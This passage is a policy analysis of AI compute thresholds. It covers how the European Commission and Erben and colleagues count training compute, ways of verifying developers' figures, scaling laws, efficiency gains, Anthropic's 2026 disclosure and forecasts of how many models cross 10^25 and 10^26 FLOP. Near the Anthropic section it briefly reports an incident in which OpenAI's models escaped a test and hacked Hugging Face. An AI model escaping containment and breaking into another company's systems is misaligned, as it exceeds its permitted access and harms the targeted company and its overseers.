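Llama is so far above the threshold that the 30% margin does not affect its status, but the margin matters for models near it. If a developer reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of 10^25. The Commission also asks for the estimate to two significant figures, which is much more precise than a 30% margin justifies.

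The two estimates for Llama are closer than usual. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and earlier research found that they can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average of the two. They specify the geometric mean in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean in an annex, but the choice makes little difference, and for Llama both come to 4.1 × 10^25.

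The Commission did not follow this advice, and a provider may submit a single estimate. This reduces paperwork but leaves out a check that every notification would have included.

Each method has a drawback for the developer. The parameter method reveals the model's size and the amount of training data, which companies often treat as trade secrets. The hardware method reveals less and works for any training technique, and Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. But it counts everything the chips did, so a developer that has to exclude some of that work from its total may be unable to separate it afterwards, unless it ran that work on different machines.

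### What "cumulative" compute includes

The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute. According to a recital, this includes the computation a developer uses to make a model more capable before release, for example by pre-training it, fine-tuning it or producing synthetic data for it. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, including those near the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters.

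Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test for the 10^25 threshold. Computation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Computation used to produce anything another developer could reuse for a different model would not count.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
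| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Answers a model generates during its own reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted under the general rule |
| Generating private synthetic data | Left out if reusable | Counted, including discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Left out |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Left out | Left out |
| Training a separate reward model | Left out | Left out |
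| Merging separately trained versions of a model | Shared training counted once, the rest added | Training of all merged versions counted |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from finished models | Only the largest counted | All counted |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Left out | Left out |

#### Reinforcement learning and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the definition has to cover more than parameter updates. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations of the game to find a better move than its neural network had suggested, then trained the network on the result. According to the JRC study, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have captured roughly 0.2% of the computation.

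The search clearly counts under Erben and colleagues' test. The positions it produced were useful because they matched the network's ability at that moment, and they would have been much less useful for training a different model. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, so the Act's threshold would not have applied to it, but developers now train language models in a similar way when they use reinforcement learning.

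For a model trained by reinforcement learning on answers it generates, the formula 6 × N × D covers only part of the computation. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If the model generates ten equally long answers to each problem and trains on one of them, each token it trains on takes 20 operations per parameter for generation and six for training. An estimate based on the formula alone would therefore omit more than three-quarters of the computation. The general rule in the Commission's guidelines covers generating the answers because this contributes to the model's capabilities, although the guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name.

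The share of compute spent on post-training has been growing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which they say they would not have expected a year earlier. They also advise against exempting training meant to make a model safer, because it is hard to separate from training that makes the model more capable.

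#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If the data is private, the Commission counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100.

Erben and colleagues wanted to exclude all reusable synthetic data from the compute count. They point out that the compute used per sample varies widely with how many samples the developer rejects, and that nobody can reliably tell synthetic text from human writing in a large dataset. One well-known dataset contains answers from 17 models, many from companies that have not disclosed their compute. But the Act's recital mentions synthetic data generation, so the Commission had little room to exclude it entirely.

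For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, generating synthetic data adds little to total training compute. In post-training, Meta typically had a model generate 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best, and it used more than 25 million synthetic examples in fine-tuning. If the 405B model had generated 30 answers of about 310 tokens for each example, this would have taken about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding the compute for processing prompts, or about 0.5% of the pre-training compute.

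Counting the compute used to generate training data could matter a lot for a smaller model that learns mainly from the output of larger ones. Its developer may have bought the data, or generated it through another company's online service without knowing how many parameters the underlying model has, and in either case has to guess the compute. Because the Commission leaves out public data, two developers could train identical models on the same text and report different totals, depending on whether the text was public.

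#### Distillation and auxiliary models

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger, "parent" model toward the small model's total. A developer could therefore train a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house, and release a distilled version whose own count is below 10^25. Another part of the guidelines may close this gap, since the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. It does not say whether this includes a separate small model trained on the large one's answers.

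Developers also use auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission excludes the compute used to train them. It does not mention the compute used to run them, which would seem to count under the general rule. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run an auxiliary model if its output is specific to the model being trained. They would also count the compute used to train the auxiliary model if the two models improve each other during training.

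Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 405B further. In one stage, the institute trained the model on about 150 million tokens of better and worse answers while running a frozen copy for comparison. Training took six operations per parameter per token, and running the frozen copy took two. The stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute Meta had used to train the original. So that developers don't have to track such small amounts, Erben and colleagues would let them leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. The Commission has no such rule, although its 30% margin has a similar effect.

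#### Merged models and failed runs

Developers sometimes average the parameters of several versions of a model to get a better one, as Meta did at multiple stages of Llama's training. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the averaged versions. Erben and colleagues would do much the same, counting any shared training only once.

Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about how to count compute for a mixture-of-experts model built from finished models. If a developer combined ten models that had each taken 10^25 FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP. They argue that combining models uses their existing abilities and does not necessarily create new ones. The Commission includes the training compute of any existing parameters that a developer builds into a model, so its total would be 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede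 that their rule would let a developer hide compute by adding many slightly smaller models to a large one, but they had seen no evidence that anyone did this.

Both leave out failed and exploratory runs. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained many small models, using up to 10^22 FLOP each, to find the best size for the large one. In the Commission's view, such experiments help the final model only through what people learn from them. Excluding them keeps totals comparable, but a model's cumulative compute can then be much lower than the compute the developer used for the whole project.

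### When a developer can know that its model will cross the line

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, so the date on which they can be said to know matters. Erben and colleagues divide the run-up to training into stages:

- Three to twelve months ahead, when a company plans its data centres, it has only a rough idea of the model's size.
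- One to three months ahead, it has a design and an approximate amount of data.
- Two to six weeks ahead, it tests the design on small models, which makes the estimate more reliable.
- Shortly before the start, it assigns chips to the run and fixes the configuration.

They consider the last stage the best time for notification, because the company can then estimate its training compute confidently but has not yet used most of it. Different parts of their study place this stage anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training begins. The Commission similarly requires an estimate before the large pre-training run.

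Meta could easily have met such a deadline, because it set its compute budget before it settled the model's exact size. The budget was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's team used the results from the small models to work out what model size would make the best use of that budget, and extrapolated to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta eventually used.

Other ways of training have no such moment. A company may keep updating one model for years, or begin with a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add reinforcement learning until the total passes 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a company should notify once it commits to a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. To deal with this, the Commission has providers monitor their compute throughout the model's life.

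A regulator learns little about risk from an early notification, because the model does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended that developers notify the regulator three times, when they allocate the chips, when training ends and when the model is final, but the Commission requires only one notification. Erben and colleagues also wanted each developer to state the number and type of its chips, their expected utilisation and the planned duration of training, so that the regulator could redo the calculation.

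### Checks the Commission can already make

A developer can cheat by understating the compute of a model it declares or by not declaring the model at all. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures and that none had an independent technical means of verifying those figures.

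The simplest check on a declared figure is to compare the hardware and parameter estimates. The Commission can legally do this because providers must document the compute, training time and energy they used, and it can request this documentation and further information. The energy figures allow a third estimate because they indicate roughly how long the chips ran.

Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the estimates as evidence of a breach. That is a very loose standard, because honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24 under one of the two methods, and the gap would be less than sixfold. A gap of less than tenfold could still prompt the Commission to ask questions. A more basic weakness is that the developer supplies all the inputs. If it understates both the number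 of tokens and the GPU-hours, the estimates will agree and both will be wrong. Outsiders can count the parameters of a downloadable model such as Llama, but they cannot tell from it how many tokens the developer used.

A regulator can also test whether a model performs too well for its declared compute. More compute generally goes with better results, so benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much a developer used. This works even for undeclared models and requires no confidential information, since anyone may run benchmarks on a model that is on the market. The Commission can demand access for its own evaluations. A high score is not proof of high compute, because the developer may have found a more efficient way to train, or distilled the model from a larger one, whose training does not count toward the total. A suspicious result is therefore best used as a reason to request documents.

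Employees may know about false figures or secret training runs that no outside test would reveal. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether the directive is enough and suggest that the authorities consider secure, anonymous reporting channels. The directive may offer little to staff who work outside the EU, as many at the largest developers do.

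### Checks that would need new law or voluntary cooperation

To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses, for how long and with what network connections. These records would give a regulator its best independent evidence of how large a training run could have been. Ansari rates their use as feasible today. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. In one set of tests, it identified training correctly 95% of the time, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise what they are doing.

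The Commission's power to request information is aimed at the providers of models, and Erben and colleagues found no clear authority in the Act for obtaining data from cloud companies. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so even a new EU law would depend on cooperation from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. Only honest developers would be likely to agree. Cloud records would also not have helped with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta trained it on its own machines.

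To find undeclared runs, a law could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The American order of 2023, since revoked, provided for such checks on foreign customers, but the AI Act has no equivalent. A customer could evade the checks by dividing its work among several cloud companies.

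Registers of large clusters would cover developers that own their machines. Regulators can compile a register from public sources, since companies often announce their purchases. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Requiring owners to declare their clusters, or chip makers to report large sales, would take new legislation in the EU. The American order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. That is far too high for the EU's purposes, because about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10^25 operations in three months. A useful European register would therefore have to include clusters some thirty times smaller than the American threshold, and it would still show only who could have trained a large model.

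Satellite images and electricity data can reveal undeclared computing clusters. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often this method raises a false alarm. Erben and colleagues would use such monitoring only as a last resort, for developers suspected of persistent fraud.

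Chips could in principle count the operations used in training. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they are meant for debugging, and software can access them too easily for a regulator to rely on them against someone determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

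## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

A compute threshold works only if models trained with more computation are generally more capable. Training compute is closely and regularly related to how well a model predicts text, which is what pre-training teaches it to do. It is less closely related to average benchmark scores, and only weakly related to individual skills. The relationship between compute and capability has also weakened as developers have found ways to get more capability from the same amount of training. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were among the most advanced in the world.

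### Scaling laws

During pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that follow. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. A widely used version, which appears in Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, is

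L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find the values of E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to real training runs. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with more of it can increase N, D or both, and each increase shrinks one of the two fractions.

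The returns diminish. If α were 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters would halve A / N^α, and another would halve it again. Each step would take ten times as much computation as the one before and remove half as much loss.

Scaling laws are reliable enough for developers to base spending decisions on them. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they let a developer estimate how much a model will improve before committing to an expensive training run. Meta used them to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

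Erben and colleagues reproduce an analysis in which the research group Epoch AI compared the loss of 231 language models with their training compute and publication date. Larger training runs clearly have lower loss, a correlation that Erben and colleagues call strong. But newer models also tend to be trained with more compute, so some of the improvement may come from better methods rather than larger runs.

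### From loss to benchmark scores

Regulators care about what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a weapon, and loss indicates this only indirectly. Forecasters often use an S-shaped curve to convert loss into expected accuracy on a task, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe. As loss falls, accuracy shows no visible change while the task is far too hard for the model, then climbs steeply, and levels off once the model gets nearly everything right. The steep part comes at a different point for each task, so the same increase in compute can greatly improve one skill and leave another unchanged.

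Some apparent jumps in ability come from how people measure it. Heim and Koessler point out that a test that gives credit only for exactly right answers hides gradual progress. They also mention tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, even larger models did better again.

Averaging over many tasks evens out some of this irregularity. Even so, Erben and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and aggregate performance as weak. It is good enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, but compute does not reliably predict performance on a single task. This limits how useful compute is for a law about large-scale harm, because the danger may depend on a single skill, such as designing a pathogen.

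*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, MIT, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In a regression that separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer, ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would therefore be expected to score about 69% with ten times the compute.

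Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from ten major developers. Much of the rest came from features of individual models, such as fine-tuning or specialisation in certain subjects.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models of the time. This is compatible with the earlier finding because it measures something different. They estimated how much of the score was due to compute for the best model from the start of the period, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The shares were 77% for the Llama model and 88% for GPT-4.5. By their figures, the compute used to train the top-scoring models had grown nearly 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any gain in efficiency.

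The frontier result explains why record scores rose so much, but it does not mean that compute can be used to rank two leading models whose training runs differ by a factor of two or three. GPT-4.5 performed rather poorly for its compute compared with OpenAI's other models.

The study probably understates the role of newer training methods. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × N × D, which misses much of the computation in reinforcement learning, and their data ends when models trained to reason at length were still fairly new. Better data is hard to get. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

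### Algorithmic efficiency

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better model designs and training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. After three years, a result that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.3 × 10^24 at the slow rate and 4.6 × 10^22 at the fast one.

Mertens and colleagues separate improvements that spread through the field from those that individual developers keep to themselves. Shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the study period, roughly early 2023 to late 2024. The factor was 11 on a test of difficult mathematics.

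The total reduction was larger for models well below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached a score of 15%, adjusted for lucky guesses. Among major developers, the compute required fell from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21, a 50-fold reduction. With small developers included, they put the reduction at close to 8,000-fold, but mention this figure only in passing.

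As methods improve, training with the same number of operations produces a more capable model. But if every developer adopted the same improvements at once, the models trained with the most compute would still be the most capable.

Ranking models by training compute becomes unreliable when developers use different methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and that Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently as they did. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. The EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's threshold differ by only a factor of ten, so a model below both could easily outperform one above both.

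### Data quality

A FLOP count doesn't reflect the quality of the training data. A token from a textbook takes as much computation as one from a page of spam, but the model may learn far more from the textbook. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, cites research in which removing duplicates and weak examples from the training data improved models without extra compute.

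Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of them. In a 2023 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 68%. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63% with similar techniques.

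These small models improved at one kind of problem. Erben and colleagues note that small models seem to lack larger ones' ability to reason flexibly across subjects. Good data can therefore make a small model strong at a particular skill more easily than strong in general. This is somewhat reassuring for a law that targets general-purpose models, although a single skill can be enough to make a model dangerous.

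### Post-training

Scaling laws describe pre-training, which used to account for nearly all of a model's training compute. In 2024, the highest share for fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model. For DeepSeek's R1, post-training took an estimated 20%. According to Erben and colleagues, this post-training improved the model's reasoning out of proportion to the compute it used, although they caution that R1 is a single case.

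Models with similar pre-training loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pre-training, according to Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But on a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pre-training loss could not reflect this gain because it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

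The comparison does not show how much computation the reinforcement learning took. If it took a lot, a count that includes post-training, such as the EU's, would have reflected some of the difference.

Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the count, partly because no scaling law relates the total of pre-training and post-training compute to capability. Adding the two assumes that an operation in reinforcement learning improves capability as much as one in pre-training, and R1's results suggest that it can improve it much more. But a count without post-training would miss a growing part of what makes models capable.

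### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the small model's total leaves out the compute used to train its larger teacher. The total measures roughly the compute needed to imitate an existing model, which can be far less than was needed to develop the abilities originally. Two models with equal totals may therefore differ greatly in capability if one learned mostly from ordinary text and the other from a strong teacher.

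Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters across the industry. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, better datasets and skilled engineering among the possible reasons some developers are so efficient, but their method cannot separate these causes.

### Reasoning at inference

A trained model can often do better if it uses more computation on each question. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or produce many answers and have a program pick the best or most common one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, the computation used to answer. If ten times as much computation raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, a hundred times as much would raise it to about 60%.

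Game-playing programs showed long before language models that a program's ability can also depend on the computation it does while running. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions per second using rules that people had written by hand, so it used almost no training compute. AlphaGo Zero learned from training, and its neural network played Go well on its own, but it played far better when it could also search through possible moves.

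A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much computation people use for each answer. A regulator cannot know that amount when training ends, and it may differ between users.

No compute trigger now in law counts inference after a model's release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and found that none addressed such inference. The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea also refer only to training. SB 27's proposed cap would cover AI agents doing research, but its trigger would still be training compute and spending.

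Erben and colleagues defend leaving inference out of a threshold aimed at developers, because the companies and people who use a model decide how much computation goes into running it.

Ansari considers the omission serious. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. He also argues that longer reasoning, software that lets models act as agents, and compression that lets them run on ordinary computers together mean that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier.

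Training compute does not fully determine what a model can do, but training still sets much of what extra reasoning at inference can achieve. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that early language models benefited less from extra inference because their answers were poor, so developers did better to spend compute on improving the model than on generating more weak answers. Extra inference became much more useful once later models produced more coherent and reliable answers.

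### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used for its Claude models. He said most of the models it had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms but also called compute an essential foundation for AI research. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

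Most of the 2026 Claude models used little training compute by the standards of earlier growth. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024. At that rate of growth, a comparable model two years later would have taken between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Those Claude models used less than a sixth of that.

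McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he later clarified that the figure includes post-training. It is unclear whether the figure also includes generating synthetic data, so people outside Anthropic cannot tell how it compares with cumulative compute as the European Commission defines it.

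"Most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. The disclosure may not describe the rest of the industry, either. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures.

His account of the cause has some outside support. A staff member at METR, which independently evaluates AI models, called gains in compute efficiency "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

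McCandlish also concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models. He cited an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

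McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold for this. If he is right, models that could break into another company's systems were below the threshold California had set to identify dangerous models. But SB 53 is narrower than the vetoed SB 1047 in other ways, so the threshold may not be the only reason.

### The critics and their opponents

Critics made similar arguments in 2024. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that July, and Cohere's policy paper drew on it. Cohere had a stake in the debate, since it develops language models and could come under such rules.

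Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming harder to predict and that smaller models often outperformed larger ones. She also argued that thresholds based on training compute ignored data quality and optimisation techniques, and that fixed numbers would soon be out of date. Cohere expected such thresholds to lead regulators to examine harmless large models and overlook more capable small ones.

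Cohere's examples support this less well than they seem to, because they compare models by size, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B. But training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twice as much as training one with 176 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have been trained with more compute.

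Cohere gave an example from image recognition. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

Heim and Koessler agreed that Hooker had raised relevant problems but thought she had misjudged what thresholds were for. Some errors are acceptable when a threshold serves as an initial filter. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond. Erben and colleagues also note that the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

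Erben and colleagues also argue that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to spend less on compute. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a company can train last year's model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to build a better one. Companies competing for the lead have good reason to choose the better model. As long as they do, the largest training runs will keep producing the most capable models, even as smaller models catch up with last year's best.

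At the frontier, the evidence up to early 2025 mostly favours the defenders of thresholds. Mertens and colleagues found that growth in compute was large enough to account for all the improvement in top scores. The wide range of compute across models also makes a threshold more useful as a rough filter. In their data, models at the 95th percentile used about 1,300 times as much compute as models at the 5th. A 41-fold difference in efficiency can reverse the order of two models with similar compute, but will seldom lift a model from the bottom of that range to the top. Below the frontier, the same study supports Hooker, because some small models did far better than expected from their compute.

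McCandlish disclosed that models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold used in California, New York and South Korea. This strengthens the critics' case at the frontier too. He explains it much as Hooker did, saying that better methods now achieve what once required more compute. A threshold that misses some of the most advanced models fails at its main purpose, even if the duties it triggers are light.

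Compute can still separate the leading developers from most others. Even a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 500 times as much computation as the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission associates with the smallest general-purpose models, and nothing McCandlish said suggests that a frontier model could be trained with only 10^23. But compute has become much worse at separating the most advanced models from the next tier, which matters for where the law sets its threshold.

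The claim about reinvestment is harder to judge. Developers may now be using the compute saved by efficiency gains for experiments, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning at inference, so their total compute use could keep growing while individual training runs stay below 10^26 FLOP. They may also still be training a few much larger models. The size of Anthropic's largest run would help settle the question, but McCandlish did not give it.

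## Where should the line be set, and when should it move?

A compute threshold that is too low places duties on the developers of harmless models, while one that is too high misses dangerous models. Because compute predicts capability only roughly, any threshold will produce some errors of both kinds, and moving it reduces one kind but increases the other.

A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to write reports and run tests unnecessarily, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold could help someone carry out a large attack before any authority has examined it. That seems to favour a low threshold, but only if the authority has time to examine all the models above it. Suppose an office has enough staff to examine 20 models a year properly. If 60 exceed the threshold, the office must either examine them all superficially or skip 40, and a dangerous model may go undetected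 either way.

Erben and colleagues list the purpose of the rules, the regulator's capacity, and the costs to developers among the things to settle before choosing a threshold. They think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Regulators also have to decide when to act. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they respond too early and leave society vulnerable if they wait.

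### How far a fixed threshold drifts

As training methods improve, a threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP gradually comes to mark a higher level of capability. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of that time matches one that would have needed

10^25 × 27 = 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

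at the start. To keep covering models of the original capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates of twofold to sixfold a year. A more recent MIT study by Mertens and colleagues found shared improvements of 7.5-fold for broad knowledge and 11-fold for difficult mathematics between two sets of models. If the sets were about 21 months apart, those improvements come to about 3.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year.

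| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | What a 10^25 FLOP model matches after three years | Time until it matches an original 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Lowest cited estimate | 8 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Assumption above | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |
| 3.2-fold | MIT study, broad knowledge | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.0 years |
| 3.9-fold | MIT study, mathematics | 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 years |
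| 6-fold | Highest cited estimate | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 years |

The threefold assumption is therefore close to the measured rate for general knowledge and somewhat low for mathematics. At either measured rate, it takes about two years or less before a model at the EU's threshold matches the performance that once required ten times the compute.

These rates are least certain for the largest models. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring efficiency at that scale is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The MIT data also ends in March 2025. McCandlish credited much of Anthropic's recent progress to better algorithms, so the rate may have risen since then, but he gave no figure.

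Drift also means that a fixed threshold treats equally capable models differently. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3.2-fold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model in December 2026 with about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model would be well below the EU's threshold, while the older one would still be above it.

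### How many models will cross the threshold

Drift matters more if developers keep building larger models, and they have been acquiring chips quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds by 2028. It is based on 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

They first projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. This figure combines the 6.3-fold growth in the database with a forecast of 3.4-fold, which they gave three times as much weight. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of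 ten of the largest accounted for 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying uncertain inputs such as the largest model's share of the total.

One forecast projects 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a 2028 median of 165. For models above 10^26 FLOP, it projects 12 to 38 by the end of 2026 and 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, with a 2028 median of 81. All ranges are 90% prediction intervals.

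Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the largest training run so far. For these they count only the new models each year, whereas their figures for fixed thresholds are running totals. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives a rough comparison:

| New models a year (medians) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
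| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The number of new models above each fixed threshold rises every year, while the number near the largest training run hardly changes. The intervals around the second number are wide, however, reaching as low as 6 and as high as 35. A narrower band, within about a factor of three of the largest run, would cover 6 to 8 new models a year in the median forecast.

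Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their intervals. This was a fairly easy test because they had built the forecast with data from those same years. Their database also omits less prominent models, which makes the counts too low, but they count some models that will never be sold in the EU.

McCandlish's disclosure gives a reason to doubt the forecast for 10^26 FLOP in particular. The forecast assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into models close in size to the largest. If other companies, like Anthropic, trained most of their 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the number of models above that threshold may be well below the forecast.

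### Two aims that need different thresholds

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, and the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. Which matters more depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether that purpose is to study the first models to reach new levels of capability or to cover every model that has reached a particular level.

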